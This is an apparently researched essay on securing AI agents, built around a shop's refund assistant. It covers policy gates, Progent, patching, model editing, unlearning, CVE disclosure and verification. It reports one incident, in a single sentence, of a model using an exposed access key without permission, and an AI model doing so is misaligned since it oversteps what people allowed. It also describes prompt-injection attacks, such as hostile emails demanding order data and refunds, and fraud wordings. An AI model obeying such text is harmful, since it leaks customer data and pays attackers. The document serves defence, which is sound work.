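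Telling the model to keep the emails secret does not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that there are far too many possible prompts to test them all, and that nobody can easily predict which ones will make a model reveal a memorised detail. As a crude rule of thumb, they proposed that developers assume someone can make a model reveal any private data it was trained on. Developers should therefore keep such data out of training, perhaps by masking the sensitive parts first.

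Masking is imperfect too. Zhu and colleagues noted that sensitive data are hard to define, and that a model may infer a hidden detail from the harmless ones around it. If only one person in a village bought a piano stool, an email about the stool identifies the buyer even if the name is masked.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since the conventionally trained model in the FlexOlmo tests produced near-copies of only a small share of its training documents. But the shop could not tell in advance which customers' emails a model would reveal, so it could not promise any customer that a stranger would never see their emails.

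Developers can also try to train a model to enforce permissions, for example by answering a manager's question and refusing the same question from a customer. The permission then becomes another learned instruction, which the model may fail to follow. OpenAI's training on ranked instructions reduced such failures but did not eliminate them. The model would also have to infer who is asking from its context, where an attacker can pose as a manager.

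Huang and Singh avoided both problems by having trusted code, not the model, choose which private experts to run for each user. This protects only knowledge that developers have managed to keep inside separable modules. The shop could more simply leave customers' details out of training and supply them when a model needs them.

### Retrieved data

Many applications search a document store and add the results to the context before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The application's code can withhold this text from the model because it is not in the weights. Some developers instead let the search return everything and use the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to tell the model to show each user only what that user is cleared to see.

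In September 2026, security specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance against relying on such instructions. They wrote that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. Once a record is in the context, only the model's behaviour keeps it from the reader, and that can fail even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues described someone who puts a whole dataset into a prompt and expects only totals and summaries, but the model may occasionally reveal individual entries.

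The guidance moves the check to the search itself. In a company whose staff use an assistant to search internal documents, it would work like this:

1. An employee logs in, and the application takes the employee's identity from the login system, not from anything typed in the conversation.
2. The employee asks a question, and code searches the document store with that employee's permissions. These come from the access system the company already runs, which may grant access by job or by attributes such as department and confidentiality label.
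3. Code removes any result the employee may not read.
4. The model receives the remaining text and writes its answer.

No prompt can make a model reveal a salary file that was never in its context. One proposed test for access is whether the employee using the model could open the file through the ordinary application. If not, an agent acting for that employee should not be able to fetch it either.

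Customers email the shop instead of logging in, so the nearest thing to a login is the mail server's check on the sender. The permissions that matter are those of the person who will read the reply, so code should give the drafting model only what that customer could see on the shop's website, such as the items, the price and the delivery status. The code should leave out staff notes, even though the clerks may read them.

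Filtering repeats any mistake in the existing permissions. If a company has left its salary folder open to all staff, an assistant that searches everything may show employees salaries that nobody had found before. Combining data creates a harder problem. An employee may be allowed to read both the staff rota and the requests for cover, but an agent could use the two to work out who is ill. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is entitled to the combined answer.

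Filtering also doesn't check who wrote a document. A customer is allowed to see their own email, but the email may contain hostile instructions, so the shop also has to limit actions.

### Refusing every call that no rule allows

A list of forbidden tool calls doesn't stop harmful calls that nobody thought to list. The AWS and SANS paper instead recommends default-deny, in which a policy gate refuses every call unless a rule allows it. It describes this as the most critical design pattern for agent security because it keeps working even when the model misbehaves. The paper also recommends that a person decide on high-impact actions, however confident the model is.

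Help Net Security reported no tests of this advice. In Jing's experiments, many disguised attacks passed a policy gate that was also default-deny. Default-deny protects a system only to the extent that its rules narrowly define what is allowed.

Rules can be much narrower if they apply to one task. Over a year, the shop's assistant needs to read every order that a customer asks about. While it handles the cracked kettle, it needs only this:

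```
allow get_order       when number == 48213
allow send_email      when to == [address on order 48213]
allow propose_refund  when order == 48213 and amount <= 35
```

With these rules in force, even the monolithic assistant could not carry out most of the hostile email's instructions. The software would refuse its requests for the last ten orders and a $200 refund. Code has to fill in the address and the amount from the order record, after checking that the sender is the buyer. If a model filled them in after reading the email, the attacker could influence the rules.

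### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

The shop's own software can enforce those rules, but an outside service, such as a payment company, can check only the credential that comes with each request. Many agents carry a permanent key or the user's own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes the dangers of both. A permanent key doesn't show who is using it, usually gives access to the whole service, and is often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. If an agent uses the user's password, the service can't tell the two apart.

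The alternative is an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of certain permissions. Programs commonly obtain tokens through the OAuth 2.0 standard. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue in the NIST post that every agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. If a clerk asks an agent to issue a refund, the payment service could then check both that the clerk may issue refunds and that this agent may do so for the clerk.

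Such a token helps with the confused deputy problem because it names the user, the agent and the permitted operation. Each request therefore shows whose authority it relies on, which Hardy's compiler had no way to specify.

Existing and emerging standards supply many of the parts. Tokens can expire quickly and work at only one service. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe a specific permission, such as a refund of up to $35 on one order, whereas an older token might cover payments in general. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the original permission along a chain of agents, so that it narrows as one agent delegates to another.

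Identity is harder to establish when the users are members of the public. NIST notes that companies have little control over the agents their customers use and may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when the customer has given the agent a password. A valid token also cannot prove that the user wanted a request, because an agent that has followed instructions on a hostile web page still presents the same token.

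### How far NIST has got

NIST's work on agent identity began with the February concept paper, which proposed a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would apply existing standards to agents. These include OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents inside organisations. They left out RAG and agents from untrusted outside sources, so the initial plan covered neither the document filtering described above nor an agent that a customer might send to the shop.

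The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The summary adds that the organisation should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. The principles cover consumer uses as well as organisations. NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

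NIST has not yet finished its guidance. In November, the page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project still listed it as soliciting comments, with no closing date. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NCCoE has released a summary of the comments. It plans to hold demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratories.

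The concept paper also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will do. Zhu and colleagues had raised the same difficulty two years earlier.

### Can anyone know in advance what an agent will need?

Access control requires someone to decide beforehand what a program may reach. Zhu and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this for open-ended requests. Tight limits will block some legitimate requests, and limits loose enough to allow all of them restrict very little.

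This argument is strongest if developers must set the limits when they build the application. Several research systems instead derive the limits from the user's request. In the simplest version, a model lists the tools the request needs and software removes the others. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter and found that it blocked more legitimate work and let through more attacks than the paper's own system. The filter doesn't restrict a tool's arguments, so an agent that has to email one colleague can email anyone.

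A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, an upper limit or a text pattern. Each rule also sets a fallback for refused calls, which can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. Ordinary code checks every call, applies the forbidding rules before the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data, and may propose changes as the agent learns more.

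In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes rules for reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The lookup returns the name "alice", and the policy model restricts Slack posts to that recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
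4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Progent's guarantee depends on telling additions from removals. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be satisfied, makes the comparison, so hostile text cannot argue with the result. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

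They tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate depended on how the system handled expansions:

| Handling of expansions | Attack success rate on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| The first policy stays fixed throughout | 2.5% |
| Software approves every expansion | 1.0% |
| Software refuses every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% |
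| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with the fixed first policy as with no defence. This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, because the policy model got nearly everything it needed from the request alone. But many of the benchmark's tasks have a clearly stated goal, whereas Zhu and colleagues worried about open-ended requests. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, and real work might need many more.

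On Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% when software approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose that setting to represent a careless user. Automatic approval also removes the guarantee, because the solver detects each expansion but the software then allows it. The 1.0% and 3.9% therefore mainly reflect how rarely GPT-4o wrote a rule that an attacker could use.

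The 0% needs similar caution because the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject any malicious address. Participants in the randomised study of permission systems were much less careful.

### When the derived policy is wrong

A policy that is too narrow can block some of the user's work. The code refuses a legitimate call and returns the reason, and the agent can then look for another way or give up. In the Slack example, software that refused every expansion would stop the task as soon as the agent had read the email.

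A policy that is too broad lets the harmful call through. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubted that even a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten rules based on that knowledge reduced the attack success rate to zero.

Hostile text can also mislead the model that updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raised this objection to Progent and added that Progent's guarantees depend on correct, complete rules, which people often get wrong. The solver requests approval for a hostile policy expansion, but it can't judge whether approval would be wise. In tests with software that approved everything, three kinds of attack on the updating step, including an automated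 search, raised the success rate only marginally. Given how Nasr and colleagues broke other defences, a more determined attacker would probably do better.

Even narrowing an agent's permissions can do harm. After step 2 of the Slack example, the agent could post to anyone until the lookup supplied a name. An attacker who controlled the lookup's result could make the policy model restrict posts to the attacker's account. The solver would accept that change without approval because it removes permissions. The harm is possible because the approved rule already let the agent post to the attacker.

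Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as a web page that steers a booking agent towards one hotel among several valid ones. Progent's AgentDojo evaluation leaves out two attacks of this type. False text in an otherwise permitted message is out of scope as well.

### Two fixed tokens and a question for the user

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) takes another approach to unpredictable requests. Its system divides the agent in two and gives each half a token with fixed permissions, instead of deriving a new policy for each request. The trusted half can use every tool on the user's behalf. The half that reads untrusted data has no access to tools by default, though developers can allow it harmless ones, such as web search. Services that check access tokens can then enforce these limits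 even if the agent's own software fails to.

As in Willison's pattern, the trusted half sees untrusted text only as a reference, such as `#DATA0`. Code alerts the user when the trusted half puts such a reference into its final answer or into a call that the other half's token would not allow, or when it tries to read the actual text and act on it. The alert shows the text, its source and its intended use, and the user can choose to trust that source once, always or never.

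Kim and colleagues measured how often an agent completed its tasks while withstanding attacks. On AgentDojo this score rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67%, and on a set of operating-system tasks it rose from 2.63% to 67.79%. The share of tasks that attackers compromised fell to zero on both.

This design leaves the user to resolve the unpredictability that Zhu and colleagues described. If someone asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, nobody knows which commands the agent needs until it has found the guide, and an attacker may have written that guide. The system then asks whether the user fully trusts the text. Kim and colleagues accept that the strictest settings would produce frequent alerts, so approval fatigue is a risk here too. A user who chooses to always trust a website also trusts whatever an attacker later puts there.

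Both systems, like Willison's pattern, assume that the person making the request is honest, so the shop should not let a model derive permissions from a customer's email. The shop should write the rules itself, one set for each of its four request types, and let code fill in the order's details. For emails of type "other", the shop cannot know in advance what the customer will need, so the rules can allow the assistant only to pass the case to a clerk.

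## What can be patched in each design?

The shop's rules for its four request types will sometimes be wrong, and its models will sometimes misbehave. Engineers repair ordinary software with patches. If the policy gate compares a refund with the order total instead of the price of the kettle, a programmer changes one comparison, reruns the existing tests to see whether anything else has broken (regression testing), and installs the new version. If the fault were in a library that thousands of shops used, the library's maintainers would publish a fix that every shop could install.

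A repair to the code around a model is a local change, tests can reveal any damage it does, and it can reach everyone affected. A repair to the model itself usually lacks at least one of these properties.

### A wording that wins refunds

Suppose fraudsters discover that the assistant pays when an email says "your courier has already confirmed the loss", even though the order record shows that the parcel arrived. In the monolithic version, the prompt limits refunds to lost or returned orders, but this wording causes the model to ignore the record. In the modular version, the email reader reports a refund request, and the gate pays because the order exists and the amount is within the limits.

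The modular shop can add a rule to the gate:

```
pay refund only when order.status in ["lost in transit", "returned"]
otherwise send the case to a clerk
```

The courier and the warehouse set the status, so a customer cannot change it, and the gate does not receive the email. No wording in the email can now trigger an automatic refund on a delivered order. The shop can test the rule with one order of each status, and neither model changes. However, an honest customer whose kettle arrived cracked must now wait for a clerk, because the status of that order is "delivered".

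The monolithic shop could put the same check in the code that runs the refund tool, where it would work equally well. That code would be a policy gate, and the shop would have started to divide its assistant. If the shop leaves the decision to the model, it has to fix the model's behaviour. The modular version has the same problem wherever a model makes the final decision. If a certain phrasing makes the drafter promise customers free delivery for life, a rule about order status won't prevent it.

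Real flaws can often be fixed in code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,888 recorded flaws in open-source AI software and found 41 that an attacker can exploit only through a model's behaviour. In 20 of these, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. All 41 had a fixed version with a code patch. However, the sample favours flaws that can be patched in code, because it came from databases of software flaws, which seldom list a weakness in a model alone.

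These patches are hard to write. When Ma and colleagues had AI agents attempt them, the agents succeeded less often than on conventional flaws. On average, 72.3% of the agents' patches passed only the functionality tests or only the security tests, so they either left the vulnerability open or broke something useful.

When no rule can express the repair, the shop has slower options. The times below are rough estimates for a small team.

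| Repair | Time and cost | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a tool's permissions or a policy rule | Minutes to hours | The shop |
| Change a prompt | Minutes, plus testing | The shop |
| Add or retrain a filter | Hours for a list of phrases, days for a trained detector | The shop |
| Add a trained prefix or steer the model's internal values | Days, with modest computing | Whoever runs the model |
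| Fine-tune | Days to weeks, mostly spent on examples and testing | Whoever holds the weights, or a customer whose supplier offers it |
| Edit or unlearn knowledge | Minutes to days, plus wide testing | Whoever holds the weights |
| Replace the model | As long as it takes to retest the whole assistant | The shop |

### Prompts and filters

The shop could add a line to the prompt telling the model to trust the order status over anything the customer writes. But the fraudster's email is in the same context and may still override that line. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan et al., 2025) found that adding "Generate safe responses" to the input reduced toxic output only marginally. A more specific instruction may do better. The new line also enters the context for every other email, so the shop has to retest cases that have nothing to do with refunds.

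A filter that blocks the fraudsters' phrase would stop exact copies of the email. It would miss rewordings such as "the delivery firm admits it lost my parcel", and it would delay honest customers whose couriers had confirmed a loss. Trained detectors catch more rewordings, but attackers who adapt can beat those too. Filters are most useful during the few hours engineers need to write and test a rule.

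### Patches that leave the weights alone

Arif and colleagues proposed something closer to a software patch. A vendor trains a prefix of 50 artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than words, and customers put it in front of every input. The vendor trains the prefix in two stages, both using answers from a safer model. The first stage trains it to make the old model imitate those answers, and the second raises their probability relative to the old model's own answers. The prefix added 0.003% to the size of Llama-2-7B, and it brought models close to the safer one on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests.

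The prefix file is so small that a vendor could send it out as easily as a software update. It would suit customers who run the model themselves, because a service that accepts only text can't load it. But the prefix influences every reply, not only the ones the patch is meant to fix.

Activation steering is another way to repair a model without changing its weights. It adjusts the model's internal values while it runs, usually to make it refuse something. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether four such methods work as local repairs. They started from prompts that a model had answered with harmful help. For each one, they tested the patched model on the original prompt, on 19 variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and on ten harmless requests that shared the original's structure or its alarming words. They also ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice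 test of knowledge.

| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Similar harmless prompts answered, before → after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST on Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 |
| CAST on Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 |
| AST on Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 |
| AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.88 |
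| AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.29 |

The first of these patches did no visible damage on MMLU, so a vendor who ran only that test would have missed that the model now refused more than a quarter of similar harmless requests. With AlphaSteer, Mistral kept answering such requests but scored ten points lower on general knowledge. These were small models, and a larger one may have more room for a precise repair. Still, a shop whose supplier announces a safety fix has reason to be cautious. The patched model might refuse a customer who wants a refund on a kitchen knife with a loose blade, because the request contains alarming words.

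### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples. The shop could collect a few thousand emails, true and false, with the right decision for each. The model would probably make fewer mistakes on similar emails.

The new weights also affect everything else the model does, so making it safer can make its other output worse. When Arif and colleagues trained their prefix, imitation alone kept the text fluent but made it only slightly safer, while preference training alone made it safer but less fluent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the loss of existing safeguards through fine-tuning as a weakness of the alignment stage, and recommend testing for lost safety behaviour.

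### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing aims to change one piece of knowledge by altering a small part of the weights. An editor first finds the layer where the model's internal representation of the subject, such as a person's name, most strongly determines the answer. If *W* is the weight matrix there, the usual method looks for the change Δ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖ + λ Σⱼ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖.

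The first sum covers the facts to change. Each *kᵢ* is the representation of a subject, and *mᵢ* is the matrix output that would lead the model to the new answer. The second sum covers a sample of unrelated text, for which the matrix should keep its current outputs, and λ sets how much weight this has.

The formula ties a subject to an answer and gives little weight to the words between them. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English. Asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models also answered "English". All nine methods the researchers tried failed this kind of test on all four datasets. The edits had taught the models an association, which could be mistaken for knowledge if the models were tested only on questions without negation.

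Editing a model can also change behaviour that the edit was not meant to affect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examines edits made with a method called ROME, one of which targeted Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model's scores on a standard yes-or-no test of attitudes hardly changed, but in open-ended answers it drifted into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, described entertainers as political figures, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) found that edits to a model's ethical behaviour barely affected its scores for general knowledge and reasoning, but this is less reassuring given that such scores would probably have missed these changes too.

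The evidence on repeated edits conflicts. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) repeatedly edited code-writing models, each time updating their knowledge of a programming interface. With most methods, including ROME, performance collapsed almost completely, even on unrelated tasks. GRACE held up best, but it keeps its edits outside the original weights, so it resembles a document store more than a patch. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports stable results on six general tasks after 1,000 successive edits. The edited model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. However, those edits changed short facts, not programming interfaces, and general scores can hide local damage.

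Some of the pessimism about model editing may come from old models and artificial tests. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) applied classic methods to recent models in ordinary chat and found that the edits generalised unexpectedly well. It also argues that many different changes to a model can fit the same edit, and nobody yet understands why a method produces one of them rather than another.

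The shop has little reason to take part in this argument, because when its returns period changes from 30 days to 14, it can edit the document that code puts into the context.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of selected training data without retraining the model from scratch. If a customer asks the shop to delete their details, the shop can delete one record from its database. But if it has fine-tuned a model on that customer's emails, it would also have to make the model unlearn them.

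Most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an attack study that found unlearning no more robust than safety fine-tuning against recovery of the knowledge. Further training on a small dataset can quickly restore it, as can some carefully worded prompts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which retraining recovered more than 88% of the unlearned knowledge.

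Retraining attacks require the weights or a fine-tuning service, so they threaten open models more than a model that strangers can reach only through the shop's email address. Newer unlearning methods may also resist these attacks better. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to models learning to suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. Its method limits which internal units may become active during unlearning, and it reports better resistance to retraining with almost no loss of general ability. Deleting a database record would still give the shop's customer stronger assurance.

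### When the supplier changes the model

Replacing the model is the slowest repair, and a supplier can force a replacement on a shop. In the modular version, the reader and drafter may both use the same model hosted by the supplier, so one update would change both. The reader might then start to label cracked kettles as "return" instead of "refund". The orchestrator would accept this because "return" is one of its four permitted words, and customers would receive return labels instead of money.

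Zhu and colleagues pointed out that nobody runs an outdated copy of a hosted model, whereas getting people to update an open model may be as hard as it has been with ordinary software. A vendor's change to a hosted model reaches every customer at once, whether it fixes a flaw or introduces one. An organisation that downloads an open model can keep the same weights for as long as it likes, but it also keeps their flaws until it installs a better version. A trained prefix would not carry over to that version, since the vendor trains it against one frozen model.

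Many suppliers let a customer pin a model by requesting a particular dated version instead of the newest, so the shop can choose when to switch. Pinning is a compromise, because it lasts only until the supplier retires that version, and the shop may miss safety improvements in the meantime. Before switching fully, the shop can run the old and new versions side by side, and change the reader before the drafter. It should keep the old prompts as well as the old version, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of any way to roll back among typical weaknesses in deployment.

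The shop's regression tests can check properties of the output, such as whether the reader returned order 48213 and the word "refund", and count how often they hold. Comparing exact text doesn't work, because even an unchanged model words its replies differently. If the old version gets 95% of emails right and the new one 90%, the shop needs about 430 test emails for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. Even if 300 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could be 1%.

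The test set could follow the design used by Canesse and colleagues. For the courier fraud, the shop would include paraphrased, translated and misspelled versions of the email, along with emails from customers whose parcels the courier really had lost.

Code around the model needs far fewer tests. Ma and colleagues avoided the models' randomness by recording representative attack outputs and replaying them against each patch. The shop can do the same by feeding its orchestrator and gate the worst things a hijacked reader could output. The result is the same every time and still holds after a model update, because the update doesn't change the code.

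### Numbering and disclosing AI flaws

A patch helps other users only if they know they need it. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number, so that suppliers and users know they mean the same one. It published more than 67,000 records between January and 18 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

Few CVE records concern the behaviour of models. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI, and two thirds of those were conventional flaws in AI software. Only 0.52% of the total involved attacks on AI itself. CIRCL's vulnerability database has only 29 records under a *Common Weakness Enumeration* class used for prompt injection. One, from November 2026, describes a chat assistant that reveals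 its hidden instructions. The record lists the application and its affected versions, but not the model.

Many specialists think a CVE number belongs to the application or framework, not the model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model misled by a hostile prompt is working as trained, that the application failed to limit it, and that a number for the model would only restate that all models are open to such attacks. NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that somebody deliberately poisoned in training. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer, but the CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view from its AI working group, which was drafting guidance on when such flaws should get numbers.

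The rules do not exclude AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid organisations that assign numbers from deciding on the type of technology alone. They allow a number even when no fix exists. But several rules assume flaws that behave like faults in code:

- Each number should cover one flaw that someone can fix independently. Retraining may lower the success rate of a hundred hostile wordings together and eliminate none of them.
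- A record should name the fixed versions. If a hostile wording works 30% of the time on one version and 2% on the next, it is unclear whether the new version counts as fixed. The rules let the assigning organisation decide whether an incomplete fix leaves a new flaw or the old one.
- Products that do not share vulnerable code should get separate numbers. One wording may work on models from several companies, which share no code.
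- A failure to detect an attack does not normally count as a flaw unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern, so most ways around a filter would get no number.

Another rule covers applications that are vulnerable because of another product they use, such as a model. If there is a secure way to use that product, each vulnerable application gets its own number. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. For refunds there is a secure way, since a gate can check the order status. If the shop had bought its assistant from a software company, the missing check would deserve a number and a fixed version, but the fraudsters' wording would not. It is much less clear whether there is a secure way to use a model in an agent that has to act on whatever a stranger writes.

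Researchers who find a software flaw usually keep it secret until the supplier has a patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) records a discussion of whether this practice can work for flaws that may never be patched. Many companies also have no process for receiving reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

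Some failures involve no attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting and disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *AI, cybersecurity weekly*. In one of the six incidents it disclosed, a model used an exposed access key without permission while answering a routine question.

Even a willing reporter may leave out details the developer needs. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that repairing a flaw depends on knowing the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, but most of the systems asked only for the model's name. Their own system asks for such details and can send one report to several developers. To report the courier wording to its supplier, the shop would need to have recorded which version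 of the model read each email.

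## What can be audited in each design?

Before a system goes into use, auditors check whether it will behave as intended, and after a dispute or break-in they reconstruct what it did and on whose authority. Dividing an application into compartments makes both jobs easier, but the models inside it are still hard to check in advance, and a log can record a model's output without showing why the model produced it.

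Suppose a customer writes that the $35 kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked, and mentions that the $180 coffee machine from order 48231 is still away for repair. The assistant refunds the coffee machine instead of the kettle, and the customer, who wanted to keep the coffee machine, complains. Either version of the assistant could make this mistake. In the modular one, the email reader returns the wrong order number, the orchestrator confirms that the sender bought the coffee machine, and the policy gate pays because the warehouse has marked the machine as returned.

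### Checking code before use

An auditor could test much of the gate exhaustively. Suppose its decision depends only on the amount requested, the price paid and the order's status, which has four possible values. Amounts and prices of up to $250 in whole cents give 25,000 × 25,000 × 4 = 2.5 billion combinations. An ordinary computer can try them all in minutes, though higher prices would remain untested.

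Formal verification can cover every price. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves mathematically that the program meets it for every input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models suit this work even though they sometimes make things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

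Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The one for seL4, an operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

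The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes. Anthropic and Theorem took 239 small test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, and turned each test's expected outcome into a property to prove. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

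The guarantee covers only those test programs, each running as a single thread on a modelled RISC-V processor with Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The libraries may have other bugs. Claude also patched the bugs it found, so the guarantee may not hold for unpatched copies of the libraries. The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look slightly stronger than it is, because the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does, while these proofs mainly rule out crashes.

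Google DeepMind published a more ambitious proof in November. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the proof shows compiled encryption code from the messaging app Signal matches its specification. AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the individual machine instructions alone and flagged 1% of the codebase for human review.

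The shop's gate is tiny by comparison, so proving it correct should now be feasible. An engineer would put the refund rule in a function that only calculates an answer, separate from the code that queries the database and calls the payment service. They would then prove the function correct and test the rest conventionally.

### What a proof leaves out

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof covers only its own specification and its own model of the world. In the coffee machine case, a proof would confirm that the gate pays only on lost or returned orders, which it did. But the shop had forgotten that the warehouse also marks machines sent in for repair as returned, so the rule itself was wrong, and a proof checker cannot detect that. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write the specification first, and that designers cannot anticipate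 everything real users will do.

The proof also takes the order number as given. Whether the customer meant that order still depends on a model.

An auditor can only sample a model's behaviour. If the model handles all *n* test emails correctly, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the reader gets fewer than one email in 10,000 wrong, the shop would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row. That result would hold only for similar emails and the same version of the model.

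The modular design lets an auditor check some claims against every possible case instead of relying on a sample. With 50,000 orders on file and four request types, the reader has 200,000 possible valid outputs, and the auditor can run all of them through a copy of the orchestrator and the gate. If none produces a refund above the price paid, a hijacked reader cannot cause one with a single email. The monolithic model can output any series of tool calls with any text in them, so an auditor cannot list its outputs this way.

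The auditor should run this check on the joined components, because separate checks can miss a fault at the interface. Suppose the orchestrator sends amounts in cents and the gate reads them as dollars. Each component could be proved correct against its own specification, yet a $1.50 refund for a missing screw on a $180 coffee machine would go out as $150. Security guarantees can be lost in the same way, as they were when Peters-Gill and colleagues connected agents that were each protected.

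Chu formalizes this problem for monitoring. If a monitor sees only one layer of an agent, and an attack leaves that layer's data unchanged, the monitor raises an alarm exactly as often as it would without the attack. The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but auditors can easily forget it. Someone who inspected only the gate's log would find nothing wrong with the coffee machine refund.

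### Reconstructing the disputed refund

The log of the monolithic assistant might contain one line about the payment:

```
14:02:08  support-assistant  refund  order=48231  amount=180.00  ok
```

This shows that the service account paid, but not which email led to the payment. If the shop also saved the model's whole context and output, an auditor could find the email. But the model picked the order, judged the claim and set the amount in one step, so the auditor would still have to guess which of these went wrong.

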